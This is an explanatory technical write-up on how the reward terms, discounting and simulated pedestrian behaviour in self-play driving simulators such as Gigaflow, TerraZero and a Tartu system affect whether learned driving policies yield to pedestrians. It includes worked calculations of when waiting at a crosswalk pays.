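# Do driving policies learn to yield to pedestrians when the reward never asks for it?

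## What the reward mentions and what it leaves out

A driving policy is a learned function that turns what a car observes into steering and acceleration. Several research groups now train such policies in simulation by trial and error. The car drives and receives a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the function to make high-scoring driving more likely. The reward penalises collisions and leaving the road, but in several of these systems it has no term for yielding to pedestrians.

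In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu trained self-play driving policies on a detailed map of the Estonian city where they eventually hope to deploy one in a real vehicle. Their reward had no term for interacting with pedestrians, yet in tests at simulated crosswalks the policy let some pedestrians cross and drove past others. Any explanation has to start from the terms the reward did contain, which are more numerous than the usual summary suggests.

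### How a policy learns from a score

The reward is the score that the simulator computes at every time step, which is a tenth of a second in the Tartu simulator. Designers build it from reward terms, each with a condition, such as the car touching the road border, and an amount. An episode is one run of the simulation, from when the cars appear on the map until the simulator resets. A Tartu episode lasts 20, 30 or 40 seconds and starts with the policy driving 32 vehicles, from bicycle-sized to bus-sized, in a square 200 metres on a side. Up to 48 more vehicles stand motionless near the roadside. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, compares the outcome of each action with a learned estimate of how well things usually go from there, and shifts the policy towards the actions that did better than estimated.

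"Better" refers to the total reward over time, with later rewards discounted. Training maximises the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a reward's weight halves with about every seven seconds of delay. Gigaflow, the system that the Tartu group set out to reproduce, uses γ = 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, so the halving takes about three and a half minutes.

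Discounting penalizes waiting even when no reward term does. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) gave their simulated drivers +1 for reaching a goal and −0.5 for a collision, with γ at 0.99. A goal 70 steps away is then worth about 0.49, so a driver gains from a collision only if it brings the goal more than 70 steps (seven seconds) closer. Such situations are infrequent in their data. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), who developed Gigaflow, met the same problem at traffic lights. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, they refer to the "impatient nature" of discounted reward. They kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less so that drivers with a heavy red-light penalty would never gain by running one.

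Both Gigaflow and the Tartu project rely on self-play, in which copies of the same policy control many of the road users at once. The policy drives the moving cars in the simulation, while some other vehicles stay still as obstacles. As the policy improves, so does the moving traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes the appeal of self-play as replacing human data with cheap, large-scale simulation.

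Self-play among identical drivers would produce rather uniform traffic, and reward conditioning is the usual remedy. Each driver draws random weights for the reward terms at the start of an episode, and the policy receives those weights as an input. One driver may receive a large penalty for a collision and another almost none. The policy doesn't receive the other drivers' weights, so it has to handle both kinds. After training, a researcher can set the weights by hand to get a different driving style from the same network. Sisask and colleagues ran their tests with the weights at the top of their training ranges, so the crosswalk results describe a driver with the full collision penalty, not the reckless drivers that also took part in training.

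Imitation learning, the main alternative, trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving, so the policy can learn to yield from any examples in the recordings. According to *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), the weakness of this approach is that recordings contain very few examples of rare and dangerous situations, such as near misses with pedestrians.

### The Tartu reward, term by term

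The Tartu reward has eight terms. In the table, v is the car's speed in metres per second, d is its distance in metres from its preferred line in the lane, a is the size of the angle in radians between its heading and the lane, and C is a weight that each driver draws separately for each term.

| Term | Condition | Amount | Range of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Car comes within 1–3 m of the next point on its route | +0.25 | fixed amount |
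| Vehicle collision | Contact with another vehicle | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Road border | Contact with the edge of the road | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Red light | Crossing a traffic-light line while it is red | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | Each step with acceleration above 3 m/s², forwards or sideways | −C | 0 to 0.01 |
| Lane centre | Each step with the heading within 60° of the lane | C(−d + 0.05/exp(d − 0.5)) | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
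| Lane alignment | Each step | C(min(cos a, 0) + 0.0025(1 − 2a/π)) | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Speed | Each step at 2.5 m/s or more | +0.00025 × max(cos a, 0) | fixed amount |

The amounts differ by several orders of magnitude. A driver with the full collision weight that hits another vehicle at 10 m/s (36 km/h) loses 2 points, the value of eight waypoints. Waypoints are about five seconds apart on average, so earning those points back takes about forty seconds of driving, the length of the longest episode. If the driver's collision weight is 0.5 or more, the crash also ends the run, so it can earn nothing more. A driver with a weight near zero loses almost nothing and keeps driving.

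The last four terms are much smaller, but they apply at every step. The speed term adds 0.0025 points per second while the car keeps moving along its lane. Harsh acceleration or braking subtracts up to 0.1 per second, and facing the wrong way can subtract about 0.25 per second, as much as reaching a waypoint adds. A stationary car still earns the lane terms if it is well placed in its lane, but it does not earn the speed term and reaches its next waypoint later.

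No condition in the list refers to a pedestrian, a crosswalk or a duty to give way. The map marks crosswalks and stop lines with special lines where a vehicle must stop when required, but only the traffic-light lines carry a penalty. Sisask and colleagues deliberately left out a penalty for stop lines because yield signs are much more common than stop signs in Tartu, the map does not distinguish between them, and they did not want a car to halt at an empty junction. They also thought they were following Gigaflow, but were not certain, because the Gigaflow paper's main text lists a penalty for running stop signs while its appendix limits the penalty to red lights.

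A reward like this always includes something for getting somewhere, although it is often loosely described as "collision and off-road penalties alone". With only penalties, a car could get a perfect score by never moving. Even the very plain reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used in 2025 has three terms: reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road.

The extra terms complicate any crosswalk test because some of them could produce behaviour that looks like consideration for a pedestrian. A car may slow down near a crosswalk because a bend follows and the comfort term penalises taking it fast. The lane terms slightly penalise swerving around an obstacle, which favours braking. At a crosswalk behind a traffic light, the red-light term stops the car whether or not anyone is crossing. These explanations are possible but unmeasured, and anyone claiming that collision penalties taught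 a policy to yield has to rule them out.

### Pedestrians in three reward functions

Designers may leave yielding out of a reward on purpose. The Farama Foundation, which publishes a widely used set of simple driving simulators called highway-env, explains why in its documentation. Its designers prefer not to specify every aspect of good driving. For example, they expect a policy to learn to keep a safe distance from the car in front even if no term rewards it, because keeping that distance is the best policy when the other car might brake at any moment.

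An implicit incentive is pressure towards a behaviour that results from reward terms written for something else. An explicit incentive is a reward term whose condition refers to a kind of road user, or to the duty to yield to it. A pedestrian is an unlisted road user when no term sets out how the car should behave towards pedestrians. A general collision penalty may still apply to an unlisted pedestrian. The pedestrian is covered if being hit triggers that penalty, and uncovered if the car can drive through them without a penalty.

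Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that Gigaflow's collision term applies to contact with "vehicles or pedestrians". The penalty is α + 0.1v, where α is a weight between 0 and 3 and v is speed in m/s; reaching a goal earns 1 point. The formula resembles the Tartu one, but the weight does not multiply the speed part, so even a reckless driver with a weight of zero loses 1 point for a collision at 10 m/s, whereas the same driver in Tartu loses nothing at any speed. Gigaflow also applies a small penalty at every time step except when the car is stationary, so that drivers are more willing to wait at lights and junctions. This exemption is the same whether the car is waiting for a pedestrian, a lorry or a traffic light.

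TerraZero is a simulator and training system from Applied Intuition. Wu and colleagues modelled its reward on Gigaflow's, with the same collision formula and range of weights, but they describe the collision term generally, as applying when the simulator detects overlap between any two agents or between an agent and an obstacle. Its agents include pedestrians, so the term covers contact with them without mentioning them separately.

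The "Pedestrian" column in TerraZero's list of weights gives the reward that a simulated pedestrian receives when the policy controls it. This reward includes, for example, a walking speed limit and a road-incursion penalty that does not apply on crosswalks. The column does not apply to cars. Wu and colleagues wrote some traffic law into the reward for cars. A car loses 5 points for a stop-line violation, and 3 points plus a speed penalty for running a red light. By the earlier calculation, a driver with the maximum collision weight loses 4 points for hitting something at 10 m/s, which is less than for a stop-line violation. The reward has no corresponding penalty for ignoring a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

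| System | What the collision term applies to | Penalty for contact | Pedestrian covered? | Term for letting a pedestrian go first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | "Vehicles or pedestrians" | α + 0.1v, α from 0 to 3 | Yes, by name | None |
| Tartu policies | "Another vehicle" | C(1 + 0.1v), C from 0 to 1 | Unclear | None |
| TerraZero | Any agent or obstacle | α + 0.1v, α from 0 to 3 | Yes, through the general term | None |

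The Tartu system provides the most direct evidence about yielding, but it is unclear whether its reward covers pedestrians. Taken literally, the wording means that hitting a pedestrian is not penalized, since the penalty is for colliding with another vehicle and Sisask and colleagues describe their policy as "receiving no pedestrian-interaction reward". But they use the word "vehicle" loosely elsewhere. The policy's input contains the nearest objects of every kind, with no label to separate pedestrians from cars, because the group's real-world perception system doesn't distinguish between them. Yet the diagram of that input is headed "Other vehicles". If the collision check also treats all objects alike, the policy receives the same penalty for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a car.

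The design of the underlying simulator, PufferDrive, does not settle whether hitting a pedestrian counts as a collision. Emerge Lab, the research group that publishes it, says the simulator checks for collisions and then assigns rewards, but that would be true whatever counted as a collision. An older version of Emerge Lab's documentation includes a setting whose name refers to vehicle collisions, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Wu and colleagues classify PufferDrive as a vehicle-only simulator, so the Tartu group probably added the pedestrians in its experiments, along with whatever rule governs hitting them.

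If the reward penalised hitting pedestrians, the policy had a direct incentive to avoid them, and the open question is why it sometimes stopped when it could have passed safely. If the reward didn't, any care around pedestrians must have carried over from what the policy learned about vehicles. This is plausible because the input had no labels, so the policy could tell a pedestrian from a vehicle only by features such as size and speed, and some vehicles in training were as small as bicycles.

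### Avoiding a collision and letting someone go first

Even if the collision penalty fully covers pedestrians, it leaves out the duty to yield to them. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic codes, sets out this duty for marked crossings without signals. Drivers must approach slowly enough not to endanger pedestrians who are on the crossing or about to step onto it, and must stop if necessary to let them cross.

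Collision avoidance is a weaker requirement than right-of-way yielding. It means not hitting the pedestrian, whether by braking, swerving, passing behind, or accelerating to pass in front. Right-of-way yielding means letting the pedestrian go first because the pedestrian has priority, even when no collision threatens. A car that speeds up and clears the crosswalk just before a pedestrian reaches its lane avoids a collision but fails to yield. A car that passes behind a pedestrian who has already crossed its lane also avoids a collision, and in many cases has let the pedestrian go first, though it may not have left a proper margin. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind a walking pedestrian as yielding, which affects how their overall rates should be read.

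The clearest case is a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. If the car drives on and the pedestrian stays put, there is no contact, so the collision penalty is zero in all three systems, whether or not it covers pedestrians. The car also reaches its next waypoint or goal sooner and keeps its reward for speed. A driver who did the same on a real street could be breaking the law, but none of these rewards penalises it.

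## How collision and off-road penalties can produce yielding

Waiting for a pedestrian delays a car's rewards for progress, so training favours waiting only where driving on has tended to bring less reward overall. A collision penalty can make waiting the better choice, and a short calculation shows when. It also predicts that the penalty won't produce yielding in some situations where traffic law requires it.

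### When waiting pays

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at speed v while a pedestrian is near its path. The car can drive on, with probability p of hitting the pedestrian, or wait k time steps until the way is clear. Let V be the discounted reward the car can expect from the rest of its drive if nothing goes wrong. Assume the collision penalty covers pedestrians, as it does in Gigaflow, and has the Tartu form, C(1 + 0.1v).

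If the car waits, its later rewards all arrive k steps late and their value falls from V to γᵏV. Waiting therefore costs V(1 − γᵏ). If the car drives on and hits the pedestrian, and the collision ends the episode, it loses the penalty and everything it would have earned afterwards. Waiting is the better choice when

p[C(1 + 0.1v) + V] > V(1 − γᵏ).

If the episode continues after a collision, the car keeps V and loses only the penalty. The condition is then

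p × C(1 + 0.1v) > V(1 − γᵏ).

The inequality describes the behavior that training leads to after enough experience, not a calculation the policy performs. In practice, p is how often driving on has led to contact in situations the policy doesn't distinguish.

### A worked example

The example assumes an endless series of Tartu waypoints, worth 0.25 points each and spaced five seconds apart, with the first five seconds away. It leaves out the smaller reward terms. Sisask and colleagues do not state their discount factor in the body of their paper, so the example assumes γ = 0.99 per 0.1-second step. Cornelisse and colleagues used 0.99 with the same step length in their 2026 paper. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses 0.99, but it took its settings from earlier work by Cornelisse's group, so it is not independent support.

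On these assumptions, V = 0.25 × 0.99⁵⁰ / (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), or about 0.38. A four-second wait is 40 steps, and 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67, so waiting reduces V by a third. The loss is about 0.13 points, or half the reward for one waypoint. For a car travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h), the collision penalty is 1.8C.

| Collision weight C | Does a collision end the episode? | Loss from a collision | The car should wait if p is above |
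|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.8 + 0.38 | 6% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.9 + 0.38 | 10% |
| Just under 0.5 | No | 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.1 | No | 0.18 | 70% |
| Under 0.07 | No | Under 0.13 | Never |

A driver with the full collision weight should wait even when a collision is fairly unlikely. At a weight of 0.1, a driver should wait only if a collision is more likely than not. Below about 0.07, a driver loses more reward by waiting four seconds than by hitting someone.

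The speed and lane terms barely alter these figures. With both included, V rises to about 0.43 and the full-weight driver's threshold stays at 6%. The comfort term matters more because it penalises a late stop. Stopping from 8 m/s at 4 m/s², the hardest braking available to the Tartu policy, takes 20 steps and loses up to 0.01 points per step. This raises the full-weight driver's threshold to about 14%. The comfort term favours braking early, since the next gentler setting, 2.67 m/s², stops the car in three seconds without any comfort penalty.

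The assumption about discounting has the largest effect. With Gigaflow's discount factor and the same endless series of waypoints, V is about 15 points. A full-weight driver would then lose so much in a collision that it should wait whenever the probability of one exceeds about 1%. But a driver with a weight of 0.1 should never wait, because it would lose 0.2 points from the four-second delay and only 0.18 from a collision. If the series stopped after eight waypoints, the most that a Tartu driver receives, the low-weight driver would lose only about 0.02 points from the delay and should wait when the probability of a collision exceeds 14%. A long horizon therefore makes drivers careful mainly when a collision would prevent them from reaching later waypoints.

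The 70% figure also assumes that the simulator applies one penalty per collision. A 4.5-metre car driving through a pedestrian at 8 m/s would overlap with them for about six steps. If the simulator applied the penalty at each step, the threshold for a driver with a weight of 0.1 would fall to about 12%.

A simpler reward would make such calculations easier to test. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which presents a benchmark for driving policies, includes one policy trained with only goal, collision and off-road terms and another trained with nearly all of Gigaflow's terms. However, the collision weight also differs, at 0.5 in the simple reward and 3.0 in the complex one. If the two policies treated pedestrians differently, the cause could be the extra terms or the higher collision weight.

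### How a penalty at contact leads to earlier braking

The policy receives a collision penalty on contact, when it is too late to brake. A car that needs three seconds to stop must start braking 30 steps before then, so the training algorithm has to link the penalty to decisions made that much earlier.

Proximal policy optimisation does this partly by passing the penalty directly back to earlier actions. It evaluates an action by how far later events departed from what the learned estimate predicted, giving more distant events less weight. With the settings Cornelisse and colleagues used, the weight falls by about 6% per step, so a collision 30 steps ahead counts for only about 16% of its full amount.

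After many collisions, the learned estimate of future reward drops as soon as a car is on course to hit something, before any contact. An action that puts the car on such a course then looks bad immediately, and braking looks good because it raises the estimate again. This can produce smooth slowing well before a crosswalk, even when the reward penalizes only contact.

Most ordinary driving goes as expected, so a policy learns little of this from it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard the steps where the outcome was close to the estimate, which removes about 80% of Gigaflow's training data. They found that this sped up training and produced more robust policies. Near-collisions are among the events most likely to be kept, although the Gigaflow paper does not report how many of the remaining steps involve pedestrians.

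### Stopping is rarely the cheapest way to avoid a collision

Besides driving on or stopping, a car at a crosswalk can pass in front of a walking pedestrian, or slow slightly and pass behind. The expected loss from each manoeuvre is roughly the loss from its delay plus its collision probability times the loss from a collision. The table shows this expected loss for the full-weight driver from the example, using collision probabilities invented for illustration.

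| Manoeuvre | Delay | Assumed collision probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass in front | None | 3% | 0.07 |
| Pass behind | 1 second | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Stop until the road is clear | 4 seconds | 0% | 0.13 |

Passing behind loses the least expected reward here, and stopping loses the most even though it is the safest. If the risk of passing in front fell below about 2%, passing in front would lose the least. So the reward favours whichever manoeuvre avoids contact with the least delay, and the pedestrian's priority has no influence on the result. In the Tartu crosswalk results, the policy passed behind a walking pedestrian far more often than it stopped, which fits this prediction.

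For a pedestrian standing at the kerb, p is the chance that they step out and the car then cannot avoid them. If the car can still brake in time after they move, it has little reason to stop beforehand. It may still have reason to slow down, because a slower car needs less distance to stop and loses less in a collision. A full stop makes sense for the full-weight driver only if driving past would lead to contact more than about 6% of the time. The Tartu policy stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians, which is more than this reasoning suggests if people standing at the kerb usually stay there. The policy may have learned a high p from how pedestrians moved in training, or it may have stopped for another reason.

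Tartu drivers behave similarly at stop signs. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In 62% of them, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Most of these violations are what one would expect from a car that stops to avoid contact and has no reward for obeying the sign.

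### When contact costs the car nothing

If the collision penalty does not apply to pedestrians, it drops out of the inequality. If contact also does not end the episode, the expected loss from driving on is zero, so the reward gives the car no reason to wait at any value of p.

Even without a penalty, contact could disadvantage the car through the physics of the simulation, for example by slowing it down. Gigaflow's simulator, however, detects collisions but doesn't simulate their effects. If a designer removed pedestrians from its collision term and added no other rule, a car that hit a pedestrian would pass straight through and carry on.

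Ending the episode when the car hits a pedestrian would give some protection to pedestrians the collision penalty doesn't cover. The car would lose V but incur no penalty, so it should wait when p is above 1 − γᵏ. For the four-second wait in the example, that threshold is 33%.

It can be hard to tell from a list of reward terms whether hitting a pedestrian is penalized. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, from the documentation of another driving simulator, MetaDrive, lists end-of-episode penalties for leaving the road, crashing into a vehicle and crashing into an object. These penalties cover pedestrians only if the simulator classifies them as objects. If it doesn't, any caution that carried over from vehicles to pedestrians would be a side effect that no reward maintains.

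### What the off-road penalty adds

The off-road penalty protects people on the pavement by keeping cars off it. A car that mounts the kerb receives the same penalty whether the pavement is empty or crowded. *Pictura* (2026), a self-play system that adapts Gigaflow's reward, applies the penalty to cars but sets it to zero for the pedestrians that the policy controls, so they can walk on the pavement without being penalised.

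Even a moderate off-road penalty seems to be enough. In the Tartu training data, vehicles with a low off-road weight hit the road border more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that cars have little to gain from hitting the border. By contrast, a car usually saves time by not waiting for a pedestrian on a crosswalk, so one would expect the collision weight to matter over a wider range.

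The protection also depends on how accurately the policy steers. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures in Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic. In 18% of them, the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it. In another 14%, the car turned away from the edge so sharply that its rear hit the edge. Either mistake could endanger a person standing right at the kerb.

The effect of an off-road penalty also depends on how the simulator detects that a car has left the road. Gigaflow checks whether the centre and corners of the car are on the road surface, and it uses extra points to catch cars that straddle a pedestrian island. The Tartu map represents the edge of the road as a line, and the penalty applies when a car hits it. If the simulator checks only for contact with the line, a low-weight driver that has crossed completely could continue along the pavement without further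 penalty. Sisask and colleagues do not report this behaviour, but they found that the policy used the oncoming lane to get around a red-light line.

The off-road penalty no longer protects a pedestrian who has stepped onto the road, because a car can drive through an occupied crosswalk without leaving the road surface. It still discourages swerving onto the pavement. For a Tartu driver with full weights, hitting the border at 8 m/s incurs the same penalty as a collision at that speed and also ends the episode. The remaining options are to brake or steer around the pedestrian within the width of the road. The penalty does not protect a person walking along a road without a pavement.

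### Ending the episode after a collision

Termination adds little to the incentives of a driver with a high collision weight. In the example, the full-weight driver's threshold would rise only from 6% to 7% without termination. Termination would make a driver with a weight of 0.1 much more careful, lowering its threshold from 70% to a little over 22%. But the Tartu rule ends the episode only for drivers with a weight of 0.5 or more, so it exempts the drivers whose behaviour it would change most, which helps to keep reckless drivers in the traffic.

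According to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide*, episodes run for their full length by default, even after a collision. The penalty for a collision is 1 point, and the reward for reaching a goal is 1 point. A driver can therefore hit something on the way and still earn the goal reward. Whether the collision is worthwhile depends on how much time it saves.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes another option, in which the simulator stops the car where it is after a collision, an off-road departure or a red-light violation. The stopped car stays on the road as an obstacle for everyone else. It loses its future progress rewards, much as it would if the episode had ended, so even a driver with a very low collision weight has reason to avoid collisions.

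Termination can also encourage crashes. It deters a driver only if the rest of the drive has positive value, so when V is negative, crashing avoids further losses. The Farama Foundation forbids negative rewards in highway-env because an agent with no good way forward might cause a collision to end the episode early. The Tartu reward does allow negative amounts. With γ at 0.99, an endless series of the largest penalties for facing the wrong way is worth about −2.5, while the penalty for a low-speed crash is little more than 1 point for a full-weight driver. Such an extreme case is unlikely because the car can usually turn round, but designers who add many small penalties need to check that continuing to drive remains better than crashing.

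### The cost of delay

The right-hand side of the inequality, V(1 − γᵏ), is the value the car loses by waiting. Designers can reduce this loss by discounting future rewards less. At Gigaflow's discount rate, the loss from a four-second wait is 1.3% of V, compared with 33% in the worked example.

Gigaflow exempts stationary cars from its time penalty, but this does very little to encourage yielding. The penalty is 0.000025 points per second, so a car that waits four seconds avoids losing 0.0001 points but misses 0.01 points of speed reward, a hundred times as much. The discount also favours going over waiting.

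The ten-second cap on red lights has a clearer effect. Gigaflow gives each driver a final goal and up to three waypoints, worth 1 point each, so a driver has at most about 4 points left to earn from goals. A driver that waits ten seconds loses about 3% of that, or 0.13 points, while the penalty for running the light can be as high as 1. If the light stayed red for two minutes, waiting would lose the driver up to 1.3 points, and even one with the highest red-light weight could gain by running it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their drivers nevertheless wait at much longer red lights in benchmark tests, and they attribute this to the policy being reactive. The policy has no memory of how long it has been waiting, so nothing prompts it to go unless its observations change.

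Gigaflow's simulator also has a rule that, according to the team, makes it easier for a car to wait in place. The policy controls the car by changing its acceleration, which makes it hard to hold the speed at exactly zero. The simulator therefore sets the acceleration to zero whenever it would change sign, and does the same for speed.

Most pedestrians clear a lane within a few seconds, so the wait for one person is usually shorter than Gigaflow's longest red lights. A steady stream of people could hold up a car for much longer. The Gigaflow paper describes a limit on waits at red lights but not on waits for pedestrians.

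*MILER* (2026), which trains a policy for driving in unstructured environments, removes the discount by setting γ to 1 to "prevent hasty agent behavior". The delay term in the inequality is then zero, so any chance of a collision is enough to justify waiting. But the car may also learn never to move. To prevent this, *MILER* starts with milder penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, and raises them over the first 2% of training, so that the car learns to reach its goal before the penalties reach full strength.

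### Collision weights in the Tartu training data

If collision penalties make drivers careful, drivers with low collision weights should crash more often. Sisask and colleagues checked this using collisions between vehicles in the last tenth of a training run. Of these collisions, 49% involved a vehicle with a weight below 0.1. Only a tenth of drivers have such a low weight, so by chance about 19% of pairs would include at least one of them. Pairs in which both drivers had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions.

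This is good evidence that the policy responds to its collision weight, as the inequality predicts. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Some of the excess may come from repeat collisions, because low-weight drivers stay on the road after a crash. Sisask and colleagues don't mention any sudden change at 0.5, where termination begins, so their account doesn't separate the effects of termination and the penalty.

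The data are less informative about pedestrians because they describe pairs of vehicles in which both drivers can brake, while the pedestrians in Tartu's training follow fixed paths and never react to a car. When one driver had a low weight, the other driver's weight made little difference to the number of collisions. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation and that one driver has limited ability to prevent it alone. A pedestrian on a fixed path does not cooperate, so the car must avoid the collision by itself. But this may also be easier, since pedestrians are slower and more predictable than reckless drivers.

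A more direct check would be to repeat the crosswalk scenarios with different collision weights and everything else unchanged. If the collision penalty causes the yielding, the policy should yield less often as the weight falls, with the sharpest decline at low weights. Sisask and colleagues ran those scenarios only at the maximum weight.

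## What the simulated traffic teaches about pedestrians

In the inequality for waiting, p, the chance that driving on leads to contact, depends partly on what the pedestrian does. A car that drives straight at someone who never reacts will hit them, but at the same speed it will usually miss someone who tends to jump clear. The same collision penalty can therefore teach a policy different behaviour depending on how the simulated pedestrians react.

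In the worked example, a Tartu driver with the full collision weight should wait four seconds only if p, the chance of a collision if it drives on, is above 6%. Suppose pedestrians in training get out of the way 95% of the time. Then p is only 5% for a car heading straight at one of them, so training favours driving on. If pedestrians never react, p is 100% and training favours braking or steering around them. A car trained with the pedestrians who usually move would have few collisions in its own simulator, but on a real street it would depend on people's reflexes to avoid hitting them.

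An early experiment with merging cars shows how much the other road users matter. In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, Tang (2020) trained a policy for a double merge, where some cars in the left lane need to move right while cars in the right lane need to move left. The reward was 100 points for completing the merge, −500 for a collision and −250 for leaving the road, with smaller terms for speed, lane position, steering and turn signal use, but none for yielding.

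At first the other cars followed fixed rules, and the policy overfitted to their behavior. Tang then replaced some of them with earlier versions of the learned policy and kept adding newer versions as training went on. The share of successful merges rose from 63% to over 98%, and the cars learned to yield, overtake and signal. The simulation had no pedestrians, so the result is about yielding between vehicles that can negotiate with each other. But a policy could overfit to scripted pedestrians in the same way.

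### Gigaflow's pedestrian-sized drivers

Gigaflow has no separate pedestrian model in training. One network controls every road user, and each road user gets a random length between 0.8 and 7 metres and width between 0.8 and 3 metres. The smallest have the footprint of a pedestrian. Only about one road user in thirty is under a metre long, so a map with an average number of road users has two or three that short.

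The simulated pedestrians resemble small cars more than people on foot. The simulator places them on the road and moves them with the same equations as a car. They earn the speed reward only above 2.5 m/s, which is faster than most people walk, and the reward's lane terms favour travelling along the road over crossing it. Their top speed is at least 13 m/s (48 km/h). None of them start on the pavement, so cars get little or no practice with a pedestrian who waits at the kerb and then steps out.

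Small agents also draw the collision weight in their reward from the same range as cars, so most of them have good reason to get out of the way. A car that trains among them learns to avoid collisions with their help. It gets much less practice with a person who hasn't noticed it.

Even so, the policy copes fairly well with pedestrians who don't react. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, where pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. In four of those collisions, a pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or already taking evasive action.

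In CARLA, pedestrians or cyclists who darted from the pavement without responding to the car caused 20% of the policy's infractions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that a policy could prevent these collisions only by drastically overfitting to that kind of scenario. Another possible factor is that nobody stood on the pavement in training, so the policy had little chance to learn to slow down for a person at the kerb.

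For a separate benchmark of realistic traffic, the team controlled pedestrians with a simple script instead of the policy. The script stopped a pedestrian when a collision with a vehicle was less than half a second away.

### Pedestrians on fixed paths

Tartu's pedestrians keep to fixed paths, so the car alone must avoid collisions. They are small square boxes that cross both at crosswalks and elsewhere, which should encourage the policy to respond to the person and not only to the crosswalk lines.

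Fixed paths may be too predictable. If the simulated pedestrians never turn back, a car can safely pass close behind them, as the Tartu policy did in most of the crosswalk tests with a walking pedestrian. A real person may stop halfway or go back for something they dropped. Sisask and colleagues do not say whether any of their paths include a pause or a change of direction.

The Tartu group ran its crosswalk tests on a Transformer, a type of neural network, that received only the current state of the traffic. It therefore could not distinguish a person who had just walked up to the kerb from one who had been standing there for a minute. Its response to a small stationary object, such as a standing pedestrian, had to reflect what such objects usually did in training.

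Many of the stationary objects near the road in training were vehicles that never moved. If some pedestrians also stood at the kerb before crossing, training would have included similar-looking situations in which the object sometimes stayed still and sometimes entered the road. This might explain why the policy stopped for some waiting pedestrians and not others, but nobody has tested this explanation.

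### TerraZero's scripted crossers and jaywalkers

Wu and colleagues trained two policies, each with different pedestrians. The first, which they call the planner, drives cars among scripted pedestrians. Some arrive at crosswalks at random times, alone, in packs, in staggered sequences or in groups walking in opposite directions. Others cross in the middle of a block.

The crosswalk script uses ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a method from robotics. Each agent changes its velocity just enough to avoid a collision, assuming the other agent will do half of the adjusting. Pedestrians would react to cars only if the script treats cars as agents to avoid, and Wu and colleagues do not say whether it does. Their illustration shows only pedestrians curving around each other.

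If the script has crossers avoid cars as well as one another, they did part of the avoiding for the planner during training. If it has them avoid only one another, they were almost as indifferent to cars as Tartu's pedestrians. The jaywalkers probably gave the planner some practice with people who don't react, since Wu and colleagues describe them as walking straight across until they clear the far edge of the road and don't mention any avoidance.

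TerraZero also places construction workers on the road, and they stand still for the whole episode. They are the only stationary people the team describes in the scripted traffic. Unless the scripted crossers also pause at the kerb, the planner could learn that a person standing still will stay there.

The second policy, the sim agent, is meant to produce realistic traffic, and it controls cars, cyclists and pedestrians together. Its pedestrians have their own equations of motion and a separate reward, in which the collision weight is at least 0.5. A car's collision weight can be zero, so some cars lose very little from a slow collision, while every pedestrian has a substantial reason to avoid one. Cars in this traffic are therefore more likely to learn that pedestrians will avoid collisions.

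Even if both policies faced pedestrians who never react, they would be hard to compare because they differ in network size and training maps, and Wu and colleagues tested them on different benchmarks. The researchers credit the planner's high score on a benchmark of rare situations to its varied training scenes, including those with jaywalkers. They do not report a training run without pedestrians, so the pedestrians' contribution is unknown.

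### Simulators with no pedestrians

Wu and colleagues list PufferDrive, Nocturne and GPUDrive as simulators that support only vehicles. A policy trained in one of these can't learn about pedestrians directly, so any caution towards them has to carry over from what it learned around vehicles, which usually cooperate in self-play.

| Training traffic | Who controls the pedestrians | Do they react to cars? | Does the car's policy receive their type? |
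|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | The driving policy, in small bodies | Usually | No |
| Tartu | Fixed paths | No | No |
| TerraZero planner | Scripts | Unclear at crosswalks, probably not elsewhere | Yes |
| TerraZero sim agent | The shared policy, with a separate reward | Usually | Yes |
| Vehicle-only simulators | No pedestrians | – | – |

### Relying on others to cooperate

Sisask and colleagues list "relying too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles" among the likely reasons that their Tartu policy performed worse than Gigaflow's. Copies of the Tartu policy did cooperate well with each other. In 63 test scenarios, two copies approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None of the scenarios ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have yielded, so the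 copies had learned to settle who went first without relying on the traffic code.

The policy did worse among vehicles that had not trained with it. In Waymax, a simple rule-based model controlled the other vehicles. Of the failures that Sisask and colleagues examined there, 14% happened when another vehicle braked and the policy's car hit it. In another 11%, the policy's car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. In CARLA, the policy's car sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but neither then made way for the other.

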